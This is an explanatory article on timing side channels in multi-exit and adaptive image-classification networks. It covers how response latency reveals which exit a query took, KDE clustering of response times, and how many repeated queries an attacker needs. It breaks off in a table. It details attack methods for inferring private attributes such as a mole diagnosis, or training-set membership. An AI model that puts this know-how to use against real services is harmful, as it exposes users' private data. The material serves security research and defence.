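# Timing side channels in neural network inference: what response latency reveals about a model and its inputs

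## Why some neural networks answer faster on some inputs

In a timing side channel, the time a computation takes reveals information meant to stay private. A neural network can have one when the amount of work it does depends on the input. Engineers design some networks this way so that they use less computation and answer faster on average. Anyone who can measure how long such a network takes on each query can then estimate how much work it did and, from that, infer something about the input.

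### Layers and exits

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a probability for each possible class, such as cat, lorry or frog. One run from the first layer to the last is called a forward pass. The number of multiplications and additions in a forward pass depends almost entirely on the size of the layers and the size of the image, so a conventional network does nearly the same work on a clear photograph of a dog as on a murky one of the same dimensions.

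A multi-exit network can answer some inputs without running all its layers. It consists of an ordinary full-depth network, the backbone, with small additional classifiers attached at several depths, any of which may give the final answer. *BranchyNet* (Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung, 2017) adds two early exits to AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (which scan the image with small filters) followed by three fully connected layers (which combine all the filter outputs). In the resulting network, Branchy-AlexNet, the first early exit branches off after the first convolutional layer and has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of its own. The second branches off after the second convolutional layer and has one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. Including AlexNet's own final classifier, a query can stop at three places, which the exit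 index numbers 0, 1 and 2 from shallowest to deepest.

Every exit produces a complete set of class probabilities, and in the most common version of the stopping rule the highest of them serves as that exit's confidence. Inference stops at the first exit whose confidence reaches a preset confidence threshold, *τ*. If *p*ₖ(*c*) is the probability that exit *k* gives to class *c*, the query stops at the smallest *k* for which

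max over *c* of *p*ₖ(*c*) ≥ *τ*.

Suppose that *τ* is 0.9 and the input is a photograph of a cat. The backbone runs as far as exit 0, where "cat" gets a probability of 0.62. This is below *τ*, so the backbone runs on to exit 1, where "cat" gets 0.94. The network returns "cat" and skips the remaining layers. A query that passes no threshold runs through the whole backbone. BranchyNet then returns the last exit's answer whatever its confidence, whereas the design in *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019) returns the most confident answer from any exit.

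BranchyNet itself measures confidence by entropy, a number that describes how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and with ten classes and natural logarithms it reaches about 2.3 when all ten are equally likely. Low entropy therefore means high confidence, and the query stops when *H* falls below the threshold. (The formula printed in *BranchyNet* lacks the minus sign, without which every image would leave at exit 0. *DistrEE* (2025), a paper on early exits across several devices, prints it correctly.) *Prediction Privacy in Distributed Multi-Exit Neural Networks* (Kannan, Feamster and Hoffmann, 2023) covers both versions with one formula, in which a function turns the probabilities into a confidence score and inference stops once the score reaches that exit's threshold. The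 paper also notes that the score is a deterministic function of the prediction. The same image therefore stops at the same exit each time it is sent to the same network, even if the measured time varies.

Teerapittayanon and colleagues tested Branchy-AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. They set the entropy threshold at 0.0001 for exit 0, which means a top probability above 99.999 percent, and at 0.05 for exit 1. Even so, 65.6 percent of the test images left at exit 0, 25.2 percent left at exit 1, and only 9.2 percent went through the whole network. The average time per image on a graphics card fell from 3.15 to 1.30 milliseconds, and accuracy rose slightly, from 78.4 to 79.2 percent. These figures are for images processed one at a time. In a batch, every image has to exit before the next batch can start, so batching reduces the savings. It should also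 make the time of any single image harder to measure, so attacks on these networks generally assume a server that handles queries one by one.

### Why designers want early exits

The argument for stopping early is that most inputs do not need a deep network. Kaya and colleagues say that a network "overthinks" on an input if a classifier attached at some earlier layer already gets the answer right. They attached six such classifiers to each of four well-known image networks, at points where roughly 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent of the computation was done, and recorded where the correct answer first appeared. On CIFAR-10, 95 percent of images did not need the full depth. The share was lower on two harder datasets, at 81 percent on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 69 percent on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

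Stopping each image at its first correct answer would have cut the average computation by 73, 55 and 40 percent on the three datasets. No deployed network can do that, since it requires having the right answer in advance. A network can instead stop once its confidence passes a threshold, which saves more than half of the computation on the two CIFAR datasets and more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, with little or no loss of accuracy. Accuracy sometimes improves, because later layers can turn a correct early answer into a wrong one.

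In the same work, Kaya and colleagues found that the pictures the first classifier got right showed typical specimens of a class, such as a Persian cat or a golden retriever in plain view. It failed on pictures where the animal was partly hidden or far from the camera. The inputs that stop early therefore have something in common, so an observer who learns that a query stopped early also learns something about what was in it.

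Early exits save energy on a battery-powered sensor if its own few layers can handle most readings, because wireless transmission to a server uses a lot of energy. They also save money for cloud companies, which pay for the computation behind every query. *Weaponizing the Exit* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud now support one-click deployment of multi-exit models. The operator can also adjust the threshold while the service is running, without retraining the model. Lowering it lets more queries exit early but reduces accuracy somewhat.

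### Cascades and skipped layers

Networks whose amount of computation depends on the input are called adaptive networks, and early exits are one of several ways to build them. Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, tested six, including Branchy-AlexNet and a Shallow-Deep Network. They class two others, RANet and MSDNet, as cascades, in which a query moves through models, or parts of a model, that need more and more computation until an answer is good enough. RANet starts with the image at low resolution and moves to higher resolutions only if the query fails its exit criterion, reusing the features it has already computed. MSDNet uses densely connected layers at several scales. The last two networks, SkipNet and BlockDrop, skip layers. SkipNet contains a small gating network that determines from the previous layer's output whether the next block of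 layers runs. BlockDrop has a separate policy network that processes the image first and selects which blocks to run in a ResNet, a very deep image classifier.

Layer-skipping allows many more routes through a network than a few early exits do. Akinsanya and Brennan counted 469 different selections of blocks in a BlockDrop model built on a 54-block ResNet. The number of blocks run can take at most 55 values, from 0 to 54. If each block takes about the same time, many of the selections must therefore take about equally long, and latency cannot distinguish them all.

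### From exit to milliseconds

Latency is the time from sending a query to receiving the answer. For a query that stops at exit *k* of a multi-exit network, it is a sum of three parts:

*T* = (*b*₀ + *b*₁ + … + *b*ₖ) + (*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ) + *ε*.

*b*₀ is the time to run the backbone up to exit 0, *b*₁ is the time to run it from exit 0 to exit 1, and so on. The *c* terms are the times for the exit classifiers that ran, including those whose confidence was too low to stop the query. The remaining term, *ε*, covers processor fluctuations, time spent waiting behind other people's queries, and network delay. The *b* and *c* terms depend on the input only through *k*, so when *ε* varies little, response times cluster around a few increasing values, one per exit.

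The exit classifiers usually add little computation. In Kaya and colleagues' version, adding all six leaves the operation count of VGG-16, a widely used image network, at 2.5 billion to one decimal place. Most of the added latency from one exit to the next comes from the backbone layers between them. Tian and colleagues timed a VGG-16 with six exits on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card and, on a second machine, inside Intel SGX, a trusted execution environment that uses hardware to hide data and code from the machine's operator.

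| Mean time (ms) | Exit 0 | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.02 | 1.33 | 1.68 | 1.96 |
| Intel SGX | 2.27 | 4.54 | 6.79 | 9.59 | 16.15 | 18.37 |

The standard deviations were at most 0.02 milliseconds on the card and 0.05 milliseconds inside SGX, far smaller than the gaps in latency between neighbouring exits. The size of each gap depends on the hardware as well as on the layers. The step from exit 3 to exit 4 takes 0.35 milliseconds on the card, about as long as the other steps, but 6.56 milliseconds inside SGX, more than twice as long as any other step there. Although SGX is built to protect data, its wider gaps make it easier to tell from the latency which exit an input took.

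### When a difference in time becomes a leak

Timing attacks come from cryptography. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can recover a private key by measuring how long a computer takes to perform operations with it, because the sequence of arithmetic steps depends on the key's bits. The slides for Akinsanya and Brennan's 2024 conference talk give the simpler example of a password check that compares a guess with the password one character at a time and returns "false" at the first mismatch. A guess whose first three characters are correct takes slightly longer to fail than one whose first character is wrong, so an attacker who can measure time precisely enough can work out the password character by character.

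Akinsanya and Brennan observe that Branchy-AlexNet is structured like a program with three return statements, and they borrow the definition of a timing channel from software. Inference produces a result along with quantities that an outsider can observe, including the time it takes. A timing channel exists if the observed time splits the possible inputs into at least two non-overlapping groups. Whether it does depends on the network, the precision of the observer's clock, and the noise.

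By that definition, nearly every multi-exit network has a timing channel, which would mean little if the groups had nothing to do with anything private. The paper therefore also requires the groups to differ in something worth knowing. Suppose the victim has sent one of two images, neither of which the attacker has ever timed. If learning the group doesn't change the odds between the two images, and this holds for every such pair, the channel reveals nothing meaningful. An attacker usually wants to learn an attribute, a property that has one of a fixed set of values for every input, such as a diagnosis or an age group. In the paper's example, a Branchy-AlexNet that classifies photographs of skin moles answers quickly more often for benign moles than for malignant ones, so a fast answer changes the odds of a diagnosis that only the patient and the clinic should know.

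### Who can be timing

Published timing attacks differ considerably in who measures the latency, and a result for one kind of attacker does not necessarily apply to another.

The simplest case is a client who times its own queries. It chooses the inputs, sees the answers, and can send the same input as often as it likes. A repeated input always leaves the network at the same exit, so averaging its times reduces the noise without hiding differences between exits. Ten repetitions cut random, independent errors by a factor of about three. In *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) averaged ten runs per sample before sorting the times into clusters, one for each exit. Such a client already knows its inputs, so it uses timing to learn about the model, for instance how many exits it has or what data it was trained on. Membership inference, which tries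 to determine whether a given example was in the training data, can do real harm. If a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, identifying someone as a member of the training set reveals that they were once a patient there. Attackers often prepare by training a shadow model, an imitation of the target, on their own data. They know which examples are members of that data and can study how the shadow model treats them.

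An eavesdropper trying to learn about someone else's input has a harder job. In Akinsanya and Brennan's scenario, the attacker is on the same network as the victim and watches encrypted traffic to the server. Encryption hides the image and the answer, but the attacker can still see each packet's size, direction and arrival time. The attacker gets one measurement per query and cannot ask the victim to send the image again. But the attacker is also an ordinary client of the service, so it can first send images whose attributes it knows and record the response times to build a timing profile. It then compares the victim's single measurement with this profile. The scenario assumes that the attacker knows when the victim's query is sent, that nobody flags the attacker's many queries as suspicious, and that its prepared images resemble what real users send. The last assumption is probably the hardest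 to guarantee.

Kannan and colleagues describe an eavesdropper who can identify the exit an input took with almost no timing measurement. A sensor holds the first part of the network and a server holds the rest. The sensor transmits its intermediate results only when the first exit is not confident enough, so the presence or absence of a message reveals the exit. The attacker knows how often the sensor takes a reading and which classes the model can predict, but has no physical access to the device and cannot make it repeat a reading. However, consecutive readings from a sensor tend to be alike. Someone who is walking now, for example, will probably still be walking a few seconds later, so the attacker can use a run of exit decisions in place of repeated measurements of one activity.

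The operator of the server can time queries more accurately than anyone else. Tian and colleagues consider a cloud company that cannot see its customers' inputs, the model's answers or the values passing between layers, because it runs the queries inside a trusted execution environment or has promised by contract not to look. The company can still time every query at the server, without the delay that the internet adds. It never holds a customer's photograph, so it cannot run the photograph again, but with so little noise one measurement is often enough. It also has the model, which it can time on its own images for as long as it likes. In their attack, the operator also alters the model before customers start using it.

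## Recovering the exit from response times by clustering

Timing a multi-exit network's answers gives the response times but not which exit produced each one. Li and colleagues recover the exits by clustering the times into groups of similar values and treating each group as one exit. They call this "time-based hyperparameter stealing", since the number and depth of the exits are hyperparameters, which the owner chooses before training the model. The attacker does not need to know the exit for any query beforehand.

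### From a list of times to exit indices

The attacker first sends the network many inputs and records how long each answer takes. The inputs can come from the attacker's own dataset or from the internet, and they need no labels. They should include both easy and hard cases, because an exit that no input uses produces no times to cluster.

The attacker then sorts the times from shortest to longest. Queries that stopped at exit 0 should come first, followed by those that stopped at exit 1, and so on. To find where one exit's times end and the next one's begin, Li and colleagues use kernel density estimation (KDE), which turns the list into a smooth curve that is high where many times lie close together and low where there are few. Ideally, each exit produces one peak.

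The attacker cuts the list at the lowest point of every valley between two peaks, so five valleys give six clusters. The number of clusters is the estimated number of exits. A cluster's rank, counted from 0 at the fast end, is the estimated exit index of every query in it. The attacker can use the same cuts to classify later queries, including other users' queries, by checking which cluster each new time falls in.

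### The density curve and its bandwidth

KDE goes back to a 1956 article by the statistician Murray Rosenblatt. For *n* recorded times *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ, the height of the curve at any time *t* is

*f*(*t*) = (1/(*nh*)) × [*K*((*t* − *t*₁)/*h*) + *K*((*t* − *t*₂)/*h*) + … + *K*((*t* − *t*ₙ)/*h*)].

The kernel *K* is the shape of the bump that each recorded time adds to the curve. It is usually the Gaussian bell curve, *K*(*u*) = exp(−*u*²/2)/√(2π). The bandwidth *h* sets the width of the bump, in the same unit as the times, so (*t* − *t*₁)/*h* is the distance from *t* to the first recorded time, measured in bandwidths. Dividing by *nh* makes the total area under the curve equal to 1.

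With a bandwidth of 0.05 milliseconds, a query that took 0.41 milliseconds adds a bump centred on 0.41. The bump falls to 61 percent of its full height at 0.46, to 14 percent at 0.51 and to about 1 percent at 0.56. The bumps from a few hundred queries with times near 0.41 add up to one tall peak, which falls almost to zero by 0.6.

In the six-exit VGG-16 that Tian and colleagues timed on a graphics card, exits 0 to 5 took 0.41, 0.73, 1.02, 1.33, 1.68 and 1.96 milliseconds on average. If an attacker's queries use the six exits equally often, and the times at each exit follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds, then a KDE curve with a bandwidth of 0.05 has six distinct peaks. Even between exits 4 and 5, the closest pair at 0.28 milliseconds apart, the curve drops to about 7 percent of the height of the peaks. The cuts fall roughly halfway between neighbouring exits,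 at 0.57, 0.88, 1.18, 1.50 and 1.82 milliseconds. If a later query takes 1.10 milliseconds, the attacker assigns it to exit 2 because it falls between the second and third cuts.

With a bandwidth of 0.2 milliseconds, the bumps for the same times are so wide that only one valley remains, near 1.5 milliseconds, in the widest gap, which is between exits 3 and 4. The attacker would conclude that the network has two exits. With a bandwidth of 1 millisecond, there is a single hump, and the network appears to have no early exits.

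### How wide is too wide

For two equally used exits, a short calculation gives the widest bandwidth that still leaves a valley. Let *D* be the gap between their average times and *s* the standard deviation of the times at each exit. Smoothing a bell curve with another bell curve gives a wider one, and the squares of the two widths add up. With enough queries, each exit therefore appears in the KDE curve as a bell with variance

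*σ*² = *s*² + *h*².

Place the two bells at −*D*/2 and +*D*/2. By symmetry the curve is level at the midpoint, which is either the bottom of a valley or the top of a single merged peak. The curvature there has the same sign as (*D*/2)² − *σ*², and a valley curves upwards, so the two exits stay separate only if (*D*/2)² is larger than *s*² + *h*². Solving for the bandwidth gives

*h* < √((*D*/2)² − *s*²).

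For exits 4 and 5 in the example, *D* is 0.28 and *s* is 0.02, so the bandwidth must stay below √(0.0196 − 0.0004), or about 0.14 milliseconds. The four other exits lower this limit by only a few thousandths of a millisecond. If *s* is at least half the gap, the formula has no solution, and no bandwidth produces a dependable valley, no matter how many queries the attacker sends.

The limit is stricter when one exit gets little traffic, because a small peak is hard to detect on the slope of a large one. If exit 5 receives 1 query for every 99 that stop at exit 4, a similar calculation gives a limit of about 0.066 milliseconds, less than half the earlier figure.

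A bandwidth can also be too narrow. As *h* approaches zero, every distinct recorded time becomes its own peak, and the attacker counts each one as an exit. More queries allow a narrower bandwidth, because the extra times fill in accidental dips within a cluster. With a Gaussian kernel, widening the bandwidth never creates a new peak, so an attacker who doesn't know the number of exits can start with a very narrow bandwidth, widen it step by step, and look for a cluster count that stays the same over a wide range of bandwidths. In the example, the count should settle at six and stay there until the bandwidth reaches about 0.14.

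Statistical software often picks the bandwidth by a rule of thumb instead. A common rule multiplies the standard deviation of all the times by 1.06 and divides by the fifth root of their number. It works well for data with a single bell-shaped peak but tends to smooth too much when there are several. For the six exits in the example, it gives about 0.14 milliseconds with 1,000 queries, which is right at the limit for exits 4 and 5. With 10,000 queries it gives about 0.09 milliseconds, which is safe.

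Neither Li and colleagues nor Tian and colleagues report the bandwidth they used. Akinsanya and Brennan, who also cluster response times with KDE, used the default value of 1 but give no unit. Their graphs show time in seconds, but a bandwidth of one second would merge all the exits of any network whose answers arrive within a second of one another. They found between two and five clusters in most of their adaptive networks, so they presumably converted or rescaled the times first. If the unit was the millisecond, exits had to lie more than 2 milliseconds apart to form separate clusters. That bandwidth would separate exits with gaps like the 3 to 11 milliseconds that Li and colleagues use in their calculations. It would fail for the VGG-16 on Tian and colleagues' graphics card but barely work for the same network inside SGX, where the smallest gap is 2.22 milliseconds. Akinsanya and Brennan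 list the choice of bandwidth as a limitation and leave other values to future research.

### Accuracy on a quiet machine

Under favourable conditions the procedure makes almost no mistakes. Li and colleagues tested it on four image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet-32), each trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and built in five versions with two to six exits. They compared each image's cluster rank with the exit it had taken. Accuracy, averaged over the five versions, was between 99.96 and 100 percent for every combination of network and dataset. The number of clusters must also have been right nearly every time, because if KDE had merged exits 0 and 1, for example, every deeper exit would have received the wrong index.

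Those conditions favored the attack because each model had a graphics card to itself and each response time was an average of ten runs. Accuracy falls when several models share a card or when network noise affects the times.

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 images with six-exit versions of three networks. They ran the networks both on a graphics card and inside Intel SGX, and again used KDE to infer the exit.

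| Network | Hardware | Exit 0 (ms) | Exit 5 (ms) | Smallest gap (ms) | Largest reported ± (ms) | Exits inferred correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Graphics card | 0.41 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 99.62% |
| VGG-16 | SGX | 2.27 | 18.37 | 2.22 | 0.05 | 99.91% |
| ResNet-56 | Graphics card | 0.67 | 4.40 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 99.20% |
| ResNet-56 | SGX | 1.68 | 12.74 | 1.74 | 0.02 | 99.90% |
| MobileNet | Graphics card | 0.68 | 2.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 99.48% |
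| MobileNet | SGX | 2.05 | 7.87 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 99.81% |

Clustering identified the exit more accurately for all three networks inside SGX, where the gaps between response times are wider. But wider gaps don't guarantee higher accuracy. On the graphics card, ResNet-56's smallest gap is more than twice that of either other network, yet its accuracy is the lowest, probably because its response times also vary the most.

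Tian and colleagues call the ± figures "observed standard deviations" but do not say whether they describe single queries or averages. In their general description of the experiments, they say that they ran each setting five times and report the mean and standard deviation. If that applies here, the figures show how much the average time varied between runs, and single queries could vary much more.

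The error rates suggest that single-query response times vary more than a bell curve would predict. If single VGG-16 queries on the graphics card followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliseconds, the halfway point between exits 4 and 5 would be seven standard deviations from either exit, and a query would almost never cross it. Yet clustering with KDE assigned about 1 query in 260 to the wrong exit. Inside SGX, the halfway point is more than twenty times the reported ± value from either exit, but about 1 query in 1,100 still ended up in the wrong cluster. Badly placed cuts could explain some of these errors, but a more likely reason is that a few queries took much longer than usual, for instance because the processor was briefly busy with something else.

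For bell-shaped noise alone to explain the VGG-16's errors on the graphics card, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.055 milliseconds. That would lower the bandwidth limit only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.13.

Tian and colleagues' results show how well response times separate the exits, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker can discover an unknown number of exits. The cloud company in their scenario knows how many exits its model has, so it could time each one separately and set thresholds halfway between their average times, without any clustering. An outside client like the one Li and colleagues describe could not do this.

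### Would other clustering methods work?

Li and colleagues say they chose KDE because k-means, k-nearest neighbours and DBSCAN are meant for multidimensional data, whereas response times have only one dimension. Akinsanya and Brennan give the same reason. The argument is unsound, and neither paper compares the methods.

K-means divides the data into *k* clusters to minimize the sum of the squared distances between each point and the mean of its cluster. This is easier for a single column of numbers, because every cluster must then be an unbroken stretch of the sorted list. Dynamic programming can find the best cuts exactly, by working out the best division of the first few response times and extending it step by step to the whole list. With more dimensions, the usual algorithm starts from a guess and can get stuck on a worse solution.

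The main drawback of k-means is that the attacker has to choose *k*, the number the attack is supposed to find. The attacker can try several values. With the VGG-16 times and a standard deviation of 0.02, the average squared distance is about 0.0069 for five clusters, since two exits have to share one. With six clusters it drops by 94 percent, to 0.0004. A seventh cluster can only split the times of a single exit, and lowers the distance by about another tenth. An attacker who plotted these values could easily settle on six. KDE needs a bandwidth instead of *k*, but as the example shows, the bandwidth also determines the number of clusters.

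K-means has trouble with exits that few queries use. If only 1 query in 2,000 reached exit 5, splitting a busy exit's response times into two clusters would reduce the total squared distance more than giving exit 5 its own cluster. K-means would still return six clusters, but most of the exit indices could be wrong.

DBSCAN forms clusters from points that have enough other points within a given distance, and labels the rest as noise. On a sorted list of times, this roughly means cutting wherever the times become sparse. The attacker chooses the distance and the minimum number of neighbours, but not the number of clusters. DBSCAN has an advantage over KDE because it can treat a few unusually long delays as noise, whereas KDE with a narrow bandwidth may turn each of them into a cluster. K-nearest neighbours is indeed unsuitable, but for a different reason. It classifies a new point from nearby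 labelled points, and an attacker who is still looking for the exits has no labelled points.

Neither paper mentions Gaussian mixtures, which may suit the problem best. This method assumes that the times come from several overlapping bell curves and estimates the average, width and share of the data for each. The attacker fits mixtures with different numbers of curves and picks one using a score that favours a close fit and penalises extra curves. The result shows how often queries use each exit and how long each takes. The mixture also gives the probability of each exit for any new time, which is more useful than a fixed cutoff to an eavesdropper who gets only one measurement. Given enough data, it can separate exits whose times overlap too much for KDE to show a valley, because two overlapping curves add up to a slightly different shape from one. But response times often have a long tail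 of slow answers, and the mixture may use an extra curve to fit the tail, falsely suggesting another exit.

Akinsanya and Brennan also write that for KDE to work, the times should roughly follow a normal distribution, which is a single bell curve. They confuse KDE with methods that assume a particular shape. KDE was designed for data whose distribution is unknown, and if the times from several exits formed a single bell curve, there would be no valleys at which to divide them.

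When the response times of different exits are as far apart as in the table above, any of the clustering methods would find nearly the same groups. The choice of method becomes important when the times of neighbouring exits overlap or when some exits are rare.

### When the clusters are not the exits

In less favourable cases, the number of clusters often differs from the number of exits. Akinsanya and Brennan timed their neural networks over a local network, with a laptop as the server, and averaged five measurements per image. Their Branchy-AlexNet has three exits and gave three clusters on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100 it gave four, containing 0.84, 6.2, 2.62 and 88.34 percent of the images. At least one of these four clusters must come from something other than a separate exit, but an observer can't tell which from the times alone.

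KDE can also err in the other direction by merging neighbouring exits, which Akinsanya and Brennan say is more likely the closer their times are. Kaya and colleagues' original Shallow-Deep Network design has seven exits, including the final one. Akinsanya and Brennan followed that configuration but found five clusters on two datasets and three on the other two. They used two backbones and do not say which one produced which result, so it is hard to tell whether the backbone or the images caused the difference.

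Changing a network's confidence thresholds can change the number of clusters, even if its layers stay the same. On the skin-mole images, the response times of the cascade network MSDNet formed two clusters when its thresholds were about 0.996 and 0.993. When Akinsanya and Brennan raised the thresholds to 0.9996 and 0.9993, the times formed three clusters. The first cluster shrank from 21 to 4 percent of the images, and the rest split into clusters of 32 and 64 percent. An attacker who counted clusters before and after the change would wrongly think that the owner had added an exit.

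A missing exit also shifts the indices of later exits, because a cluster's rank depends only on how many clusters are faster. If none of the attacker's inputs stopped at exit 2 of the example network, the queries from exits 3, 4 and 5 would receive the indices 2, 3 and 4. The gap from 0.73 to 1.33 milliseconds would be about twice as wide as the others, which might make the attacker suspicious. But an unusual gap can also occur when no exit is missing, as it does between exits 3 and 4 when the same network runs inside SGX.

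In networks that skip layers, a cluster represents a range of total computation rather than an exit, and two images in it may have gone through quite different blocks. The BlockDrop model with 469 different routes produced only two clusters on CIFAR-10, with 4.8 and 95.2 percent of the images. A smaller BlockDrop model with 15 blocks and 53 routes also produced two, the first with just 0.27 percent. A valley between clusters appears only where few images need a particular amount of computation.

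The number of clusters did not increase with network size for SkipNet either. The version with 54 blocks gave five clusters and the version with 18 blocks gave six. Two of the five clusters each held 0.01 percent of the images, or one of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. These two images probably had the fastest and slowest response times, too far from the rest for KDE to group them with other images.

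The clearest evidence that clusters don't always correspond to exits comes from networks without early exits. As a control, Akinsanya and Brennan ran the same analysis on ordinary versions of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-110, using the skin mole images and a set of face photographs in three age groups. AlexNet and ResNet-110 gave one cluster on each dataset, as they should. VGG-16 gave two on both, with the images divided roughly 73 to 27 for the moles and 26 to 74 for the faces. Li and colleagues' interpretation of clusters would imply that VGG-16 has two exits.

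Akinsanya and Brennan also trained a small neural network to guess an image's class from its response time. For the ordinary VGG-16, it classified 50.0 percent of the mole images correctly, against 50 percent for random guessing, and 34.57 percent of the face images, against 33.33 percent. It reached 56.1 percent in the smaller mole cluster but did worse than chance in the larger one, and the paper gives no margins of error. The two clusters therefore seem to have had little or no relation to the images.

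Akinsanya and Brennan don't explain the second cluster. The laptop may have run more slowly for part of the experiment. A slow period that covered all five measurements of some images would produce two separate groups of averages, whereas slow measurements scattered at random would also have produced averages in between.

An attacker can check whether something other than the exit is splitting the response times into clusters by sending one input many times over the whole session. A repeated input always stops at the same exit, so its times should form a single cluster. If they form two, the server or the connection is causing the split, and the attacker can't count them as separate exits.

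## How much noise the method tolerates

Clustering finds the right exits when the gaps between their response times are large compared with the random variation in each one. On an idle machine that variation is tiny, but shared processors, queues and network connections can make it many times larger than the gaps. An attacker can average out much of the variation by sending the same input repeatedly, but an eavesdropper who sees a query only once can't.

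### Where the noise comes from

A network's own arithmetic takes almost exactly the same time on every run. Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues (2020), in *Serving DNNs like Clockwork*, ran a ResNet-50 image classifier 11 million times, one input at a time, on an otherwise idle graphics card. At most 1 run in 10,000 took over 0.03 percent longer than the median. ResNet-50 needs about 3 milliseconds, so that margin is around a microsecond. The researchers attribute this consistency to the absence of conditional branches in ordinary networks. A multi-exit network has a branch at every exit, but all queries that stop at the same exit run the same operations, so their times should be nearly as steady.

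Most of the noise comes from the system around the network. When several jobs share a graphics card, the card divides its execution units and memory among them by rules the manufacturer doesn't publish. The operating system decides which program gets a shared processor core, and when. In Gujarati and colleagues' tests, running several inferences at once let the card answer up to 25 percent more queries per second but made the slowest responses about 100 times slower. A server may also have to copy a model onto the card before using it, which takes about 8 milliseconds for ResNet-50, more than twice as long as the inference.

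Queues add delays that depend on other people's inputs. In the VGG-16 that Tian and colleagues timed inside SGX, a query that stops at exit 0 takes 2.27 milliseconds and one that runs to exit 5 takes 18.37. If the short query arrives just after the long one and has to wait for it, its answer takes more than 20 milliseconds, and an outside observer would assign it to the deepest exit. The network connection also adds delays in both directions, and these change with traffic.

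The constant part of the delay, such as the minimum travel time to the server, remains after averaging, but it shifts all the clusters equally and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. It causes problems only when the attacker compares times measured from different places, such as a victim's response time and a timing profile recorded closer to the server. Akinsanya and Brennan avoid this by assuming that attacker and victim share a network and a location. Averaging reduces noise that varies independently from one query to the next. It does little against slow changes in delay, and a server can be set up to add delays that averaging doesn't help with.

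### How many repeats an attacker needs

Li and colleagues calculate the number of repeats with a Z-test, a standard test of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. They assume each response time includes Gaussian noise with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Let *D* be the gap between two neighbouring exits. The attacker takes one input from each exit and sends both *N* times.

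Each average then has a variance of *σ*²/*N*, and the difference between the two averages has a variance of 2*σ*²/*N*. The mean noise *μ* is in both averages and cancels out. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the difference gives

*Z* = *D* / (*σ*√(2/*N*)).

The usual 95 percent standard requires *Z* to be at least 1.96. Solving for *N* gives

*N* ≥ 2(1.96*σ*/*D*)².

With a gap of 3 milliseconds and noise of 10 milliseconds, 1.96*σ*/*D* is 6.53, its square is 42.7, and the attacker needs 86 queries per input. The number of queries grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise quadruples it. Li and colleagues suggest estimating *σ* by sending a single input many times, typically more than 100. An estimate from 100 Gaussian measurements is typically off by about 7 percent, which puts the calculated *N* off by about 14 percent.

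The "95 percent confidence" in this calculation means that if both inputs had the same true response time, their averages would differ by at least this much only 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that the attacker identifies 95 percent of exits correctly. The formula is also optimistic, because it uses the true gap, while an attacker has only a measured one. With the minimum *N*, the measured *Z* falls short of 1.96 about half the time, and the attacker misses a real difference.

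Sorting individual inputs is harder still. Suppose the attacker knows the average time of each exit and sets a threshold halfway between them, 1.5 milliseconds from each. After 86 repeats, an input's average time has a standard deviation of 10/√86, or 1.08 milliseconds. The threshold is therefore 1.39 standard deviations from each exit's average, so about 8 percent of inputs are misclassified. An exit in the middle of the network has neighbours on both sides, which doubles its error to about 16 percent.

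For an error of 5 percent against one neighbour, the cut has to be 1.645 standard deviations away:

*N* ≥ (2 × 1.645*σ*/*D*)².

This gives 121 queries in the example. With a neighbour on each side, 1.96 replaces 1.645 and the number rises to 171. The same calculation for the range of gaps that Li and colleagues consider, with noise of 10 milliseconds, gives:

| Gap between exits (ms) | Queries by the Z-test | Queries for 5% error, one neighbour | Queries for 5% error, two neighbours |
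|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86 | 121 | 171 |
| 5 | 31 | 44 | 62 |
| 7 | 16 | 23 | 32 |
| 9 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 11 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

Some attacks tolerate more errors than this. Li and colleagues report that their membership inference attack still worked well when the accuracy of the exit indices fell by more than 30 percent.

### When repeating stops helping

All these numbers depend on noise that is independent, Gaussian and stable, and real systems can violate each condition.

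Requests sent a few milliseconds apart are often delayed by the same cause, such as a congested router. Suppose an attacker sends all the repeats of one input before starting on the next, and the delays of any two repeats have a correlation of 0.1. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the standard deviation of the average never falls below 10 × √0.1, or 3.2 milliseconds. If two kinds of input differ by 3 milliseconds in mean latency, a cutoff halfway between the means misclassifies about 32 percent of inputs even after a million repeats. The attacker can reduce the problem by sending every input once, then every input a second time, and so on, so that a slow period affects all of them about equally.

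Delays are also lopsided, because an answer can arrive a second late but never a second early. One answer that late adds 10 milliseconds to an average of 100 repeats, more than three times the gap in the example. The median is less sensitive to these outliers, and a low percentile may be better still, since the fastest answers were delayed the least.

If the noise or its average changes during the session, an *N* calculated in a quiet hour will be too small in a busy one, and inputs sent at different times will seem to come from different exits. Repeating an input helps only if the server runs the same model on it each time. If the operator changes the confidence threshold partway through, the input may move to another exit. If the server caches its answers, the response times for repeats of an image don't depend on the exit.

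### Sixteen models on four cards

After their near-perfect results with one model per graphics card, Li and colleagues ran sixteen models at once, four to a card, and again averaged ten runs per input. The share of exits they identified correctly fell for every network and dataset:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
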